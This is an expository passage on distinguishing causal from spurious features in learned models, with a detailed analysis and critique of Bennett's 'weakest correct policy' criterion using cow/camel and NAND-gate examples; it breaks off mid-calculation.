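# Criteria for preferring causal over spurious features in learned models

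## What makes a feature causal or spurious

Machine learning fits a rule, called a model, to examples. The model takes an input such as a photograph and returns an output such as a label. It relies on features, which are properties of the input such as the outline of an animal, the colour of the ground or the order of words in a sentence. A feature is causal if the correct output depends on it, so that changing the feature can change the correct output. A feature is spurious if it predicts the correct output in the training data but the correct output does not depend on it. Because both kinds are predictive during training, the examples alone often provide no basis for preferring one to the other. Researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing between them, but these do not always favour the same features.

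A feature is causal for a target if intervening on the feature, which means setting its value from outside rather than observing it, changes the target. A spurious feature correlates with the target, but intervening on it leaves the target unchanged. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives an example with three variables: X₁ is random, Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise. Both X₁ and X₂ correlate with Y, so observing a large X₂ is good reason to expect a large Y. But replacing the equation for X₂ with a fixed value of one million does not change Y, because X₂ does not appear in Y's equation. Fixing X₁ at one million does raise Y, so X₁ is a causal feature for predicting Y and X₂ is a spurious one.

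Spurious features make a model less accurate when the data change. An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital or one camera, and a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured one such shift using fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations. It mislabelled 19% of new animal images from those locations and 41% of images from nine others in the same region, with much the same mix of species. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations, so scenery outside the crop cannot fully explain the gap. A shift like this shows that the model relied on something local, but doesn't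 identify what it was.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The standard illustration comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who offered it as a thought experiment. A network learns to tell cows from camels, most of the cows stand in green pastures, most of the camels stand in deserts, and the network ends up sorting landscapes. (Some later accounts, including Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, trace the example to Beery and colleagues. They trained no such classifier. Their paper opens with three photographs of cows that a commercial tagging service had labelled, and "cow" was among the top five tags for the pasture and missing for both beaches.)

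In a stricter version that is easier to reason about, an animal's shape determines the correct label, every training cow stands on grass, and every training camel stands on sand. Shape and background can combine in four ways, but only two appear in training. Three rules label the four combinations as follows.

| Shape | Background | In training? | Shape rule | Background rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
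| cow | grass | yes | cow | cow | cow |
| camel | sand | yes | camel | camel | camel |
| cow | sand | no | cow | camel | cow or camel |
| camel | grass | no | camel | cow | cow or camel |

The permissive rule accepts either answer when shape and background conflict. Like the other two rules, it makes no mistakes on the training pictures. With two unseen combinations and two labels, four single-answer rules fit the data: the shape rule, the background rule, a rule that answers "camel" only when shape and background both indicate a camel, and a rule that answers "cow" only when both indicate a cow. If rules can also accept either answer for an unseen combination, nine fit in total.

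A policy is a rule that selects or limits the outputs for given inputs, and a correct policy permits exactly the correct outputs on the inputs observed so far. All nine are correct policies with a training accuracy of 100%, and their accuracy would still be equal if we added another million photographs of cows on grass.

Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard, fails here too, because a random split puts the same two combinations in both halves. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with pictures of stars and moons. In their training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons appeared at the top left or bottom right, and moons were smaller. A network could therefore pass any test on similar pictures by using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. A plain fully connected network learned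 location, and its performance dropped to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. They note that a convolutional network could not have learned location because of how it is built, so which of the rules that fit the data was learned depended on the architecture.

In larger systems, an even more arbitrary factor can determine which features a model uses. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They trained the same systems repeatedly, varying only details such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values, then ran stress tests on the resulting models to probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. Models that had done equally well on held-out data performed differently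 on the stress tests, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. This variation suggests that the data did not lead every model to the same defect.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish a tie, where certain combinations never appear in the data (statisticians call this a lack of positivity), from a conflict, where the spurious feature improves prediction and the model with the best test score has to use it. Their example of a conflict is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the image, so ignoring them lowers test accuracy. But they would be absent in use, when the network is supposed to help form that judgement. The strict cow and camel example is a pure tie because the shape rule loses no accuracy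 on the training data. A criterion that breaks ties well may not help at all with conflicts like the one over surgical ink.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the common term "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They found the same pattern in animals. Rats in one laboratory told maze walls apart by the smell of the paint, although they had seemed to be distinguishing fine shades of colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision.

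Many cases come from medicine, and a recent one has the same structure as the cow and camel example. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise peripheral artery disease in images from two scanners of the same model, and varied how strongly scanner and disease were correlated in the training set. When the two coincided completely, the networks' predictions followed only the scanner. Even a partial correlation made performance fall steadily on test images where the correlation had weakened or reversed.

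Language models can also use grammar as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the trained wording. It still scored 93% when antonyms replaced key words, which should have invalidated the question. Its score fell to 40% when the same facts appeared in the sentence pattern of a different subject. The model was relying partly on the pattern instead of the meaning, but the pattern alone was not enough, since the model scored only 13% when random words filled it.

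Models often rely on shortcuts partly because shortcuts are easier to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, collects evidence that ordinary training, which minimises average error, tends to find whichever pattern is easier to learn, and that it favours spurious features when they are less noisy than the relevant ones. The survey also cites cases in which models learned the spurious pattern even though it was not easier.

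### Two questions that share the word "causal"

Researchers call a feature "causal" if it causes the correct answer in the world, but they also use the word for a feature that causes the model's output. A feature can be causal in one sense but not the other.

*Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020) points out that a cow moved from a meadow to a beach is still a cow. The background therefore has no effect on the correct answer, but it has a large effect on the output of a network that has learned to classify by background, which changes from "cow" to "camel". Shape determines the correct answer but has no effect on this network's output. Calling a feature's effect on the model "reliance" leaves "causal feature" free to mean a feature on which the correct answer depends.

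*UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, examines the data and the classifier separately. It first searches the data for pairs of a label and an attribute where knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label (P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)). It then tests which of those attributes the trained classifier relies on. The inequality alone cannot separate spurious attributes from causal ones. If half the animals in a dataset are cows and only the cows are on grass, learning that there is grass raises the probability of "cow" from a half to one, and so does learning that the animal is cow-shaped. Deciding which association is spurious requires further knowledge about the task.

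Reliance is easier to measure, because anyone with access to a model can change its inputs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) replaces the core feature with an independent draw, leaves the spurious feature in place, and checks whether the output still tracks the original label. In the running example, this means pasting animals at random onto the old backgrounds. If the answers still match the old labels, the model is using the background. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the spurious feature. It holds the question fixed, adds or removes an irrelevant tag, and counts how often an AI agent's choice of tool changes. Both methods intervene on the input, but they start from a feature that somebody has already judged spurious and can't be used to check that judgement.

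Whether a feature is judged causal or spurious depends mostly on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts* illustrates this with images of water birds and land birds, which tend to appear against water and land respectively. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but when the same images are classified by habitat, the background matters and the bird's features become spurious.

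Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12, about 4%, used a causal definition. The most common idea, in 126 papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to carry over to new data. Other criteria were whether the feature was relevant to the task (104 papers), whether using it would do harm (80), and whether a human would use it (53). Many papers combined several of these.

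The definitions can classify the same feature differently. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. Tidal range therefore predicts moonlight, and will continue to do so. The link is spurious under the causal definition, since changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but it is sound if judged by whether it carries over to new data. Javed and colleagues define a spurious feature as one whose relation to the target changes over time. They decline to call the stable features causal, because a stable feature might still turn out to be spurious in some part of the world the learner has not yet explored. That caution seems right, because stability is only evidence about causes, and a definition that equates the two loses the distinction between a feature that reliably predicts the correct answer and one that makes it correct.

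### What a selection criterion can draw on

A selection criterion is a principle for choosing among rules that fit the observed data equally well. Since the rules tie on accuracy, the criterion has to use something else. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training sets of models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on new distributions, and concludes that without further assumptions, the familiar data cannot reliably show which model to use elsewhere. It adds that a model that does well on one new distribution may have done so by accident.

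Description length, the length of a statement in a chosen language, is a common measure of simplicity, but choosing the shortest rule that fits could easily select the spurious feature in the example. A few pixels are enough to detect green ground, while an outline takes many, so the background rule is probably shorter in a language of pixels. In a language with a ready-made word for "cow-shaped", the two rules are about the same length.

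A criterion can also be based on what a rule permits. Under Michael Timothy Bennett's theory of weakness, the preferred policy among correct ones is the one that constrains outputs least. Across the four rows of the table, the permissive rule allows six pairings of picture and answer, while the shape and background rules allow four each. Simply counting pairings would rank the permissive rule first and leave the other two tied, so the method of counting matters a good deal.

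Data from several environments can help distinguish causal features from spurious ones. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cows that stand on grass 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies, which suggests that it is spurious. Invariance methods select features whose link to the label stays the same across environments. This works only if the environments differ in the relevant way. If every cow in every country stands on grass, adding more countries doesn't help.

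The remaining option is to intervene, which settles the question in this example. If one cow is placed on sand, the correct label is still "cow". This refutes the background rule and also the permissive rule, which allows an answer now known to be wrong. Three of the nine rules remain, and placing a camel on grass eliminates all but the shape rule. However, models usually learn from a fixed sample that other people collected, and, as Bell and Wang observe, nobody can go back and intervene on the scenes in such a sample.

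## How the weakest correct policy is defined and chosen

A learner that cannot intervene can still compare the rules that fit its sample by how much each one permits. A crude measure is the number of pairings of picture and answer that a rule permits. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposed a more exact count and called it weakness. He has since changed much of the terminology, and the "situations", "decisions" and "models" of 2023 are now inputs, outputs and policies. Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, gives the current definitions and renames weakness "freedom" because, he says, people hated the old name.

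### Statements and their extensions

The formalism starts from a set of states, Φ, which are mutually exclusive ways the world could be. It assumes only that states differ, and nothing about what they contain. A program is a set of states rather than a piece of code. For example, the program "the light is on" is the set of all states in which the light is on. A vocabulary is a finite set of programs that represents the distinctions a particular body or machine can make. It is finite because a bounded physical system can hold only a finite amount of information.

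A statement is any set of programs from the vocabulary that are all true together in at least one state. The empty set is also a statement, one that asserts nothing. The set of all statements is the language, L.

Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), illustrates this with a NAND gate, an electronic component with two inputs whose output is off only when both inputs are on. Its vocabulary has three programs: *a* (the first input is on), *b* (the second input is on) and *c* (the output is on). Three programs give eight possible selections, but a working gate never has both inputs and the output on together, which leaves seven statements: {}, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. A statement that leaves out *b* doesn't specify whether the second input is on or off.

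A completion of a statement is any statement that contains everything in it and possibly more. The extension of a statement is the set of all its completions, including itself, and its weakness is the size of that set:

Ext(l) = {y ∈ L : l ⊆ y}

w(l) = |Ext(l)|

In the gate's language, the empty statement has a weakness of 7 because every statement completes it. The statement {c} has a weakness of 3 because its completions are {c}, {a, c} and {b, c}. The statement {a, c} has a weakness of 1 because adding *b* would describe an impossible state. Adding a program to a statement always reduces its weakness, because at least the original statement is no longer a completion. In languages with continuous values, where counting is impossible, Bennett replaces the count with a measure of the extension's size.

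### Correct policies, and which one to take

A task is a pair of sets, the inputs I and the correct outputs O. An input is a partial description of a situation, and an output is any completion of an input, so an output contains its input, unlike a label. In chess, for example, the input could be a board position, the outputs would be the sequences of moves that begin there, and the correct outputs would be the sequences that end in a win for a given player.

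A policy is a statement that limits which outputs the learner may choose. Given an input, the learner picks an output that completes both the input and the policy. The policy is correct for the task when

Ext(I) ∩ Ext(π) = O

The left-hand side contains every output that the policy permits on the task's inputs, and this set must exactly match the set of correct outputs. A policy that permits everything is therefore incorrect if any output is wrong, so a learner can't meet the definition by choosing a policy that rules nothing out. Producing one correct output isn't enough, because an incorrect policy can do that too.

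Suppose the gate has one observed input, {a}, and its correct output is {a, c}. This means the first input is on and the output should be on too. The possible outputs are {a}, {a, b} and {a, c}. The empty policy permits all three, so it is incorrect. The policies {c} and {a, c} are correct because each permits only {a, c}. The other four statements are incorrect policies.

Bennett's selection procedure is to find all the correct policies, then take one with the largest extension. Here that is {c}, whose extension is larger by 3 to 1.

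All correct policies permit the same outputs, O, on the observed inputs, so they can differ in weakness only through statements outside Ext(I), which concern cases the learner has not yet met. The extension of {c} contains {a, c}, which is about the observed case, and two other statements, {c} and {b, c}. The extension of {a, c} contains only {a, c}.

Those other cases matter because the learner must generalise beyond what it has seen. Bennett calls the observed cases a child task and the larger set a parent task. The parent has all the child's inputs and at least one more, and its correct outputs include all of the child's. Suppose the parent adds the input {b}, with the correct output {b, c}. The policy {c} is still correct, but {a, c} now fails because it excludes {b, c}. That policy required the first input to be on, which happened to be true in the only case observed. Choosing by weakness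 removed this accidental detail before the new case arrived, as one would want from a filter for spurious features.

Bennett condenses the idea into a maxim he calls Bennett's Razor, "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary", where "necessary" means necessary for correctness on the observed task. He reasons that nobody knows which possibilities will come about, and a less specific statement contradicts fewer of them. How specific a statement is doesn't depend on its length, since the short sentence "All things are blue crabs" rules out nearly everything, while a long sentence can rule out nothing.

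### Cows and camels in the permission language

The gate's language fits the cow and camel example poorly, because a policy in that language is a list of things that all hold at once and cannot express an "if". Suppose the vocabulary has six programs: cow-shaped, camel-shaped, grass, sand, labelled "cow" and labelled "camel". A correct policy has to be part of every correct output. The outputs "cow-shaped, grass, labelled 'cow'" and "camel-shaped, sand, labelled 'camel'" have no program in common, so only the empty statement is contained in both, and it also permits the wrong labels. This vocabulary therefore has no correct policy for even the two training pictures. Bennett's thesis handles tasks with several classes by adding a program that discriminates between the classes, following a point Gabriel Simmons made in a comment on Bennett's earlier work.

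The 2026 paper constructs a language in which such rules are easy to write. It has a finite set of contexts, here the four kinds of picture, and a finite set of outputs, "cow" and "camel". A permission profile lists the outputs that a rule allows in each context, with at least one output per context. The programs in the vocabulary are exclusions, such as "a cow on sand may not get the answer 'camel'". Four contexts and two outputs give eight exclusions. A statement is any set of exclusions that leaves each kind of picture at least one answer, and each statement corresponds to exactly one profile. Each kind of picture can be allowed "cow", "camel" or both, so there are 3⁴ = 81 profiles.

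In this language, completing a policy means adding exclusions. If a rule permits *a* outputs in some context, there are 2^a − 1 ways to narrow them down, counting the option of leaving them alone and not counting the option of excluding them all. The choices in different contexts are independent, so Bennett multiplies them:

w(π) = ∏ (2^a − 1), taken over all contexts

A context with one permitted answer contributes a factor of 1. A context with two contributes 3, since the rule can keep both answers, only "cow", or only "camel". With three permitted answers, the factor is 7.

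The learner checks correctness separately for each context. For each observed picture, the policy must permit exactly the answers that the data show to be valid, and it may permit any answer for unobserved pictures. Bennett proves that this is the original condition, Ext(I) ∩ Ext(π) = O, applied to each context with its own small vocabulary and the empty statement as the input. The separation is needed because applying the condition to all 81 statements at once, with the empty statement as the only input, would make Ext(I) the whole language. The policy's extension would then have to equal O, so at most one policy could be correct and there would be no need to choose the weakest.

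Bennett does not discuss cows and camels. The counts below apply his definitions to them, and the conclusions are not his.

Every correct policy answers "cow" for a cow on grass and "camel" for a camel on sand, so each of these combinations contributes a factor of 1. The nine correct policies differ only on the two unseen combinations.

| Answer for a cow on sand | Answer for a camel on grass | Weakness | Correct once a cow on sand is in the data? |
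|---|---|---|---|
| either | either | 9 | no |
| cow | either | 3 | yes |
| camel | either | 3 | no |
| either | cow | 3 | no |
| either | camel | 3 | no |
| cow | camel (the shape rule) | 1 | yes |
| camel | cow (the background rule) | 1 | no |
| cow | cow | 1 | yes |
| camel | camel | 1 | no |

The shape rule and the background rule each score 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The permissive rule scores 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, so it is the weakest. Its nine completions are the nine correct policies, so choosing it keeps every option consistent with the data.

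One cow on sand, labelled "cow", rules out the background rule and the permissive rule, leaving three correct policies. This treats the observed label as the only valid answer, which is reasonable for animals but would be wrong for a task such as translation, where one example shows only one of many good answers. The weakest of the three policies, which scores 3, answers "cow" for a cow on sand and leaves camels on grass undecided. If the examples also include a camel on grass, only the shape rule remains, so weakness is no longer needed to choose a policy.

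So weakness never selects the shape rule over a correct alternative in this example. It rejects both the background rule and the shape rule from the start, for the same reason. The formula depends only on how many answers a rule permits in each context, not on why it permits them, so every score would stay the same if shape and background swapped roles. The criterion drops any commitment that the data do not require, including the causal link between a cow's shape and the answer "cow" on sand.

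Dropping both has some value. A learner with the permissive rule may give either answer for a cow on sand. If it chose at random, it would be right half the time on the two conflicting pictures, whereas the background rule would always be wrong and the shape rule always right. But the permissive rule is not a correct policy for the parent task of all four pictures, because that task allows only one answer for each. The shape rule is the only one of the three that is correct for the parent task. This doesn't contradict Bennett's proof that weaker policies are more likely to generalise, because the proof assumes all possible parent tasks are equally likely and doesn't guarantee this for any particular one.

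### When a spurious condition makes a rule weaker

In the gate example, the extra detail *a* made the policy stronger, so choosing the weakest correct policy removed it. In a rule with an "if" part, extra detail can instead make the policy weaker.

The rule "if the animal is cow-shaped, answer 'cow'" excludes the answer "camel" for cows on grass and cows on sand. The rule "if the animal is cow-shaped and stands on grass, answer 'cow'" excludes it only for cows on grass. The second rule mentions the background, which is spurious, but it constrains less because it applies less often. Doing the same for camels turns the shape rule into "if cow-shaped and on grass, 'cow'; if camel-shaped and on sand, 'camel'; otherwise either". This is the permissive rule, which scores 9, while the shape rule scores 1. Maximising weakness therefore favours keeping the background in the rule's conditions.

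The gate's policy {a, c} includes the claim that *a* is true, which rules out every case where *a* is false. A rule that uses *a* only as a condition doesn't include that claim, and it imposes no constraint when *a* is false. Whether a preference for weaker policies removes or keeps a spurious feature therefore depends on whether the feature is one of the policy's claims or a condition on them.

The learner would also keep conditions other than the background. Suppose its language also distinguishes day from night, and all the training pictures were taken in daytime. There are now eight contexts, two of which it has observed. The shape rule still scores 1. A rule that answers by shape in daylight and permits either answer at night scores 3⁴ = 81, and the rule that permits either answer in all six unseen contexts scores 3⁶ = 729. Each further distinction that was constant during training gives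 the learner another way to weaken its rule, whether or not it has anything to do with animals.

In a full permission language, the weakest correct policy gives the observed answers in the observed contexts and permits everything everywhere else. It resembles a lookup table, except that a table that returns a default answer for unfamiliar entries would be less weak. The policy makes no mistakes about unseen cases because it makes no predictions about them. A weakness criterion can therefore yield predictions only if the vocabulary cannot express this policy.

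### What the vocabulary lets a learner learn

Bennett calls a vocabulary and its language an "abstraction layer". *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) compares it to a window onto part of the environment. Bennett gives the example of a maze robot whose vocabulary consists of a few sensor readings, such as a wall being close, and a few movements, such as pivoting right. The robot cannot turn left and has no program for doing so. No statement in its language means "turn left at the wall", so it could not learn that policy from any amount of experience.

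A restriction like the robot's can also help. A learner that cannot perceive backgrounds has only two contexts, cow-shaped and camel-shaped. It has observed both, so its only correct policy is the shape rule, which gives the right answer for all four kinds of picture. A learner that perceives only backgrounds also has exactly one correct policy, the background rule. If it is then shown a cow on sand, it can record only that sand goes with both answers. Both learners were trained on the same photographs and applied the same criterion. The first succeeded because someone had left the spurious feature out of its vocabulary, which required already knowing which feature was spurious.

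The criterion can also fail to select a policy when the vocabulary is too coarse. Suppose a learner has only two programs, "every label follows shape" and "every label follows background", and judges them by the answers they permit on the training pictures. The programs disagree about cows on sand, so they cannot both be true of the same rule, and the language's only statements are the empty one and each program alone. The empty statement permits wrong answers on the training pictures, which rules it out. Each of the others has only itself as a completion, so the shape rule and the background rule tie at 1, and the selection procedure has no step for breaking ties.

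One extra program can break this tie in either direction. If the program is "no cow on sand gets the answer 'camel'", the shape rule wins by 2 to 1. The shape rule is compatible with the program and now has two completions (itself alone, and itself together with the program), while the background rule is incompatible with it and still has one. If the program is instead "no cow on sand gets the answer 'cow'", the background rule wins by the same margin. Neither program gives the learner new information about animals, since the winning rule already implied it. The winning rule still gains a completion because weakness is the number of statements, and statements that are true in exactly the same states are counted separately.

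Bennett acknowledges in his 2026 paper that changing the language changes the score, and says that anyone comparing policies must fix the language beforehand. This prevents a researcher from adjusting the language until a favoured model scores best, but it doesn't show which language to choose.

Bennett's thesis offers a way to rank vocabularies by their "utility of intelligence" for a task. This is the largest value of |Ext(π)| − |O| among the correct policies, which is how much larger the weakest correct policy's extension is than the set of correct outputs. For the gate's one-input task, it is 3 − 1 = 2. Bennett argues that the best choice is the vocabulary with the highest utility for the task, together with the weakest correct policy in it. Utility is greatest when the vocabulary contains every possible program, but finite resources rule that out in practice.

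The animal example gives a reason to doubt this ranking. By Bennett's account, utility is lowest when a task has only one correct policy, as it does for the learner that cannot perceive backgrounds. Yet that is the learner that labels every picture correctly. If it could perceive backgrounds, a weaker policy would also be correct, and the weakest one would not determine a label for half the pictures. Utility measures how much a vocabulary lets a policy leave open, but a vocabulary can have high utility and still supply no answers for new cases.

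DeepMind's Apperception Engine, a working program, shows the same dependence on vocabulary. Richard Evans and colleagues built it to explain sequences of observations using only rules that apply to all objects of a kind. It generalises well, and Bennett attributes this to weakness, because the designers chose a vocabulary suited to such sequences and the restriction to general rules keeps the engine's hypotheses weak. He adds that the engine cannot represent anything it cannot state as a general rule. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the permission counts, where a rule about all cow-shaped animals is stronger than a rule about cow-shaped animals on grass. It could still hold in a language that cannot state the narrower rule, but then the designers' choice of vocabulary would explain at least as much of the engine's success as weakness does.

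Bennett's 2024 paper also notes that larger vocabularies make learning less tractable, because a vocabulary of *n* programs can have up to 2ⁿ statements. Even the permission language, which rules out many combinations, has about 3.5 billion policies for 20 contexts with two answers each (3²⁰). In that language, the weakest correct policy can be written down directly without searching through them, but this is not generally possible in a language with more structure.

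For a neural network, we must also decide when the network counts as permitting an output. The 2026 paper starts with the simplest convention, that a model permits every output it gives a probability above zero. Most classifiers and language models end with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never returns exactly zero. Bennett points out that such models all permit every output, so the raw count cannot rank them. The count also ignores how probability is distributed. He compares a model that gives three outputs probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001 with one that gives them ½, ½ and 0. The first has a factor of 7 and the second a factor of 3, although the first almost always produces the same output.

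Bennett's remedy is to decide in advance what counts as permitted, but this choice can affect how weak a shortcut appears. For example, a network that has learned to classify by background might give a picture of a cow on sand a 99.9% probability of "camel" and a 0.1% probability of "cow". If any positive probability counts as permission, the network permits both answers and gets a factor of 3 for that picture, the same as the permissive rule. If the threshold is 1%, it permits only "camel" and gets a factor of 1.

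## Why weaker policies are said to generalise better

Bennett defends choosing the weakest correct policy with a theorem. Before it meets the parent task, the learner must choose among the policies that are correct for the child task. According to the theorem, if every task in the learner's language is equally likely, the weakest of these policies has the best chance of also being correct for the parent task.

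In 2023 Bennett defined a policy as generalising to a task if and only if it is a correct policy for that task, and kept the definition in 2024. Under this definition, a policy that permits a wrong answer alongside a right one does not generalise.

### The two proofs of 2023

Bennett split the theorem into two propositions. Proposition 1 is that choosing by weakness is sufficient to maximise the chance of generalising. In current terms, the proof takes a child task with inputs I and correct outputs O, and a policy π that is correct for that task.

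1. Let U be the set of all statements outside Ext(I). None of them can be an output of the child task, but they may be outputs of the parent.
2. The policy permits some of these unseen statements, namely U ∩ Ext(π).
3. Because every correct policy permits exactly O inside Ext(I), the weakness of π is |O| + |U ∩ Ext(π)|, which grows only with the part of U that π permits.
4. A set of n things has 2ⁿ subsets. Bennett takes 2^|U| as the number of ways in which the parent could go beyond the child, and 2^|U ∩ Ext(π)| as the number of those to which π generalises.
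5. All tasks are equally likely, so the probability of generalising is the second number divided by the first:

P(π generalises) = 2^|U ∩ Ext(π)| / 2^|U|

The denominator is the same for every policy, and the numerator doubles with each additional unseen statement the policy permits, so the weakest policy has the highest probability.

In the NAND gate example from the previous section, the child task has the input {a} and the correct output {a, c}, and its correct policies are {c} and {a, c}. Four of the seven statements lie outside Ext(I): {}, {b}, {c} and {b, c}. The policy {c} permits two of them, so its probability is 2²/2⁴, or 1/4. The policy {a, c} permits none, so its probability is 2⁰/2⁴, or 1/16.

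Proposition 2 is that weakness, or some function of it, is also necessary to maximise the probability of generalising. A policy can generalise to the parent only if its extension contains all the parent's correct outputs, so the extension must have at least as many members as there are correct outputs. The weakest policy is the most likely to have an extension this large, and Bennett concludes that a learner must choose it.

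Both of Bennett's results assume that tasks are uniformly distributed and that weakness is well defined. He accepted that another criterion could do better than weakness on "cherry-picked" pairs of child and parent tasks, but argued that it would have to do worse over all tasks taken together.

### What the powers of two count

The proof of Proposition 1 has a gap at step 4. The following argument uses only Bennett's definitions, but it does not come from Bennett or from a published critique.

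There are 2^|U ∩ Ext(π)| sets of future outputs that fit within what the policy permits. A policy can permit every correct output and still be incorrect, because it might also permit wrong ones. Suppose the gate's parent task adds the input {b}. Only the statements {b} and {b, c} complete {b} without completing {a}. Each can be correct or incorrect, so four parent tasks are consistent with what the learner has already seen.

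| Correct outputs of the parent | All permitted by {c}? | Is {c} correct? | All permitted by {a, c}? | Is {a, c} correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {a, c} and {b, c} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {a, c} and {b} | no | no | no | no |
| {a, c}, {b} and {b, c} | no | no | no | no |

By Bennett's definition of correctness, {c} and {a, c} each generalise to exactly one of the four parents. The published method instead counts the weaker policy, {c}, as correct in the first two rows and {a, c} as correct in only the first. But {c} is incorrect in the first row because it permits {b, c}, which is a wrong output there.

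The same tie occurs for any language and any child task. For a given set of parent inputs, a policy is correct only if the parent's correct outputs are exactly the completions of those inputs that the policy permits, and there is only one such set of outputs. So for each way of enlarging the child's set of inputs, every policy that was correct for the child is correct for exactly one parent. The gate has six statements besides {a} that could be added as inputs, in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, so {c} and {a, c} each generalise to 63 parents. If all parents are equally likely, choosing the weakest correct policy gives the learner no better chance of generalising than choosing a correct policy at random.

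The problem is clearer when Bennett applies his formula to a learner that has seen nothing. The probability becomes 2^|Ext(π)| / 2^|L|, where L is the whole language. It is highest for the empty policy, and Bennett comments that someone with no information should assume nothing. But every statement completes the empty policy, so the formula gives it a probability of 1. The empty policy should then be correct for every task, yet it is incorrect even for the gate's one-input task. Counting by the definition instead gives each of the gate's seven statements 128 tasks, one for each possible set of inputs.

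Proposition 2 has a different gap. A policy needs a large enough extension to generalise, and the proof maximises the probability of meeting that condition instead of the probability of generalising. The empty policy always meets the condition because it has the largest extension in any language, but it is correct only where every possible output is correct.

Weaker policies regain some advantage if we require every input to have at least one correct output. The definition of a task allows an input to have none, and many of the 63 parents of {a, c} depend on this. In the first row of the table, for instance, nothing that completes {b} is correct. Under the requirement, {c} generalises to 31 parents and {a, c} to only 7, because {a, c} contradicts more of the possible inputs. The requirement favours policies that can respond to more inputs, which weaker policies often can, but this is a different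 property from weakness. The nine rules that fit the training pictures of cows and camels still tie, because each gives at least one answer to every picture.

### The repair in the thesis

In a footnote to his thesis, Bennett credits the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose with pointing out that he had miscounted the number of tasks. He calls the error significant and says he has corrected it by adding several steps. The chapter also includes updates from later work, such as his *Optimal Policy Is Weakest Policy* (2025), a paper for that year's conference on artificial general intelligence.

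The new proof defines the "policy task" of a policy as a task whose correct outputs are the policy's entire extension. Bennett assumes that the unknown parent is either the policy task of some correct policy or a child of one. He then argues that a policy correct for a larger task is also correct for its children, so the learner should choose the policy whose policy task has the most children. To count them, he treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, whatever their inputs. π is then supposed to generalise to 2^|U ∩ Ext(π)| non-equivalent parents, which gives the same ratio as in 2023.

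The gate is a counterexample to the claim about children. The policy task of {c} has the correct outputs {c}, {a, c} and {b, c}. The definition of a child requires only that its inputs and correct outputs all belong to its parent. By that definition, the parent task in the first row of the table, whose only correct output is {a, c}, is a child of the policy task of {c}, but the policy {c} is incorrect for this child.

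Treating tasks with the same correct outputs as equivalent also changes what is assumed to be equally likely, from individual tasks to groups of tasks. The 63 parents of {c} fall into three groups by their correct outputs: 3 have only {a, c}, 12 have {a, c} and {b, c}, and 48 have all three statements in the policy's extension. The 63 parents of {a, c} form a single group, because {a, c} is the only output that policy permits. {c} therefore leads {a, c} by three to one if the groups are equally likely, but has no lead if the tasks are equally likely, as the theorem assumes.

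A policy can also get credit for a group without being correct for most of the tasks in it. Both policies get credit for the group in which only {a, c} is correct, although {a, c} is correct for all 63 of its tasks and {c} is correct for 3.

The thesis's version of Proposition 2 adds that a weaker policy is strictly more likely to be large enough. It still equates being large enough with generalising, so the second gap remains.

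These proofs have had little independent scrutiny. Bennett reports Belrose's objection in a footnote, but Belrose doesn't appear to have published it separately. Gabriel Simmons's comment on the 2024 paper is about tasks with several classes, not the probability of generalising. The university accepted the thesis without corrections, and one anonymous examiner called the work rigorous and described weakness as its unifying principle. The passages Bennett quotes from this examiner praise the theory in general terms and don't discuss the count.

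### Compatibility with future demands

Bennett's more recent results are mathematically sound for a different event. They concern whether a policy permits all the outputs that will be required in the future, rather than exactly the right outputs. A policy that permits them all is compatible with the future.

According to the June 2026 revision of *The Wrong Razor*, choosing the weakest correct policy is Bayes optimal "under exchangeable unseen requirements". A choice is Bayes optimal if it has the best average result for a given set of probabilities. Requirements are exchangeable if their probability depends on how many there are and not on which ones they are. The original version, from April 2026, describes them as "unseen-requirement growth", which fits the idea that the future adds requirements and doesn't forbid anything.

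A short calculation shows why weakness helps under this assumption. Suppose that k of the u unseen statements turn out to be required, with every set of k equally likely. A policy that permits b of the unseen statements is compatible with probability

C(b, k) / C(u, k)

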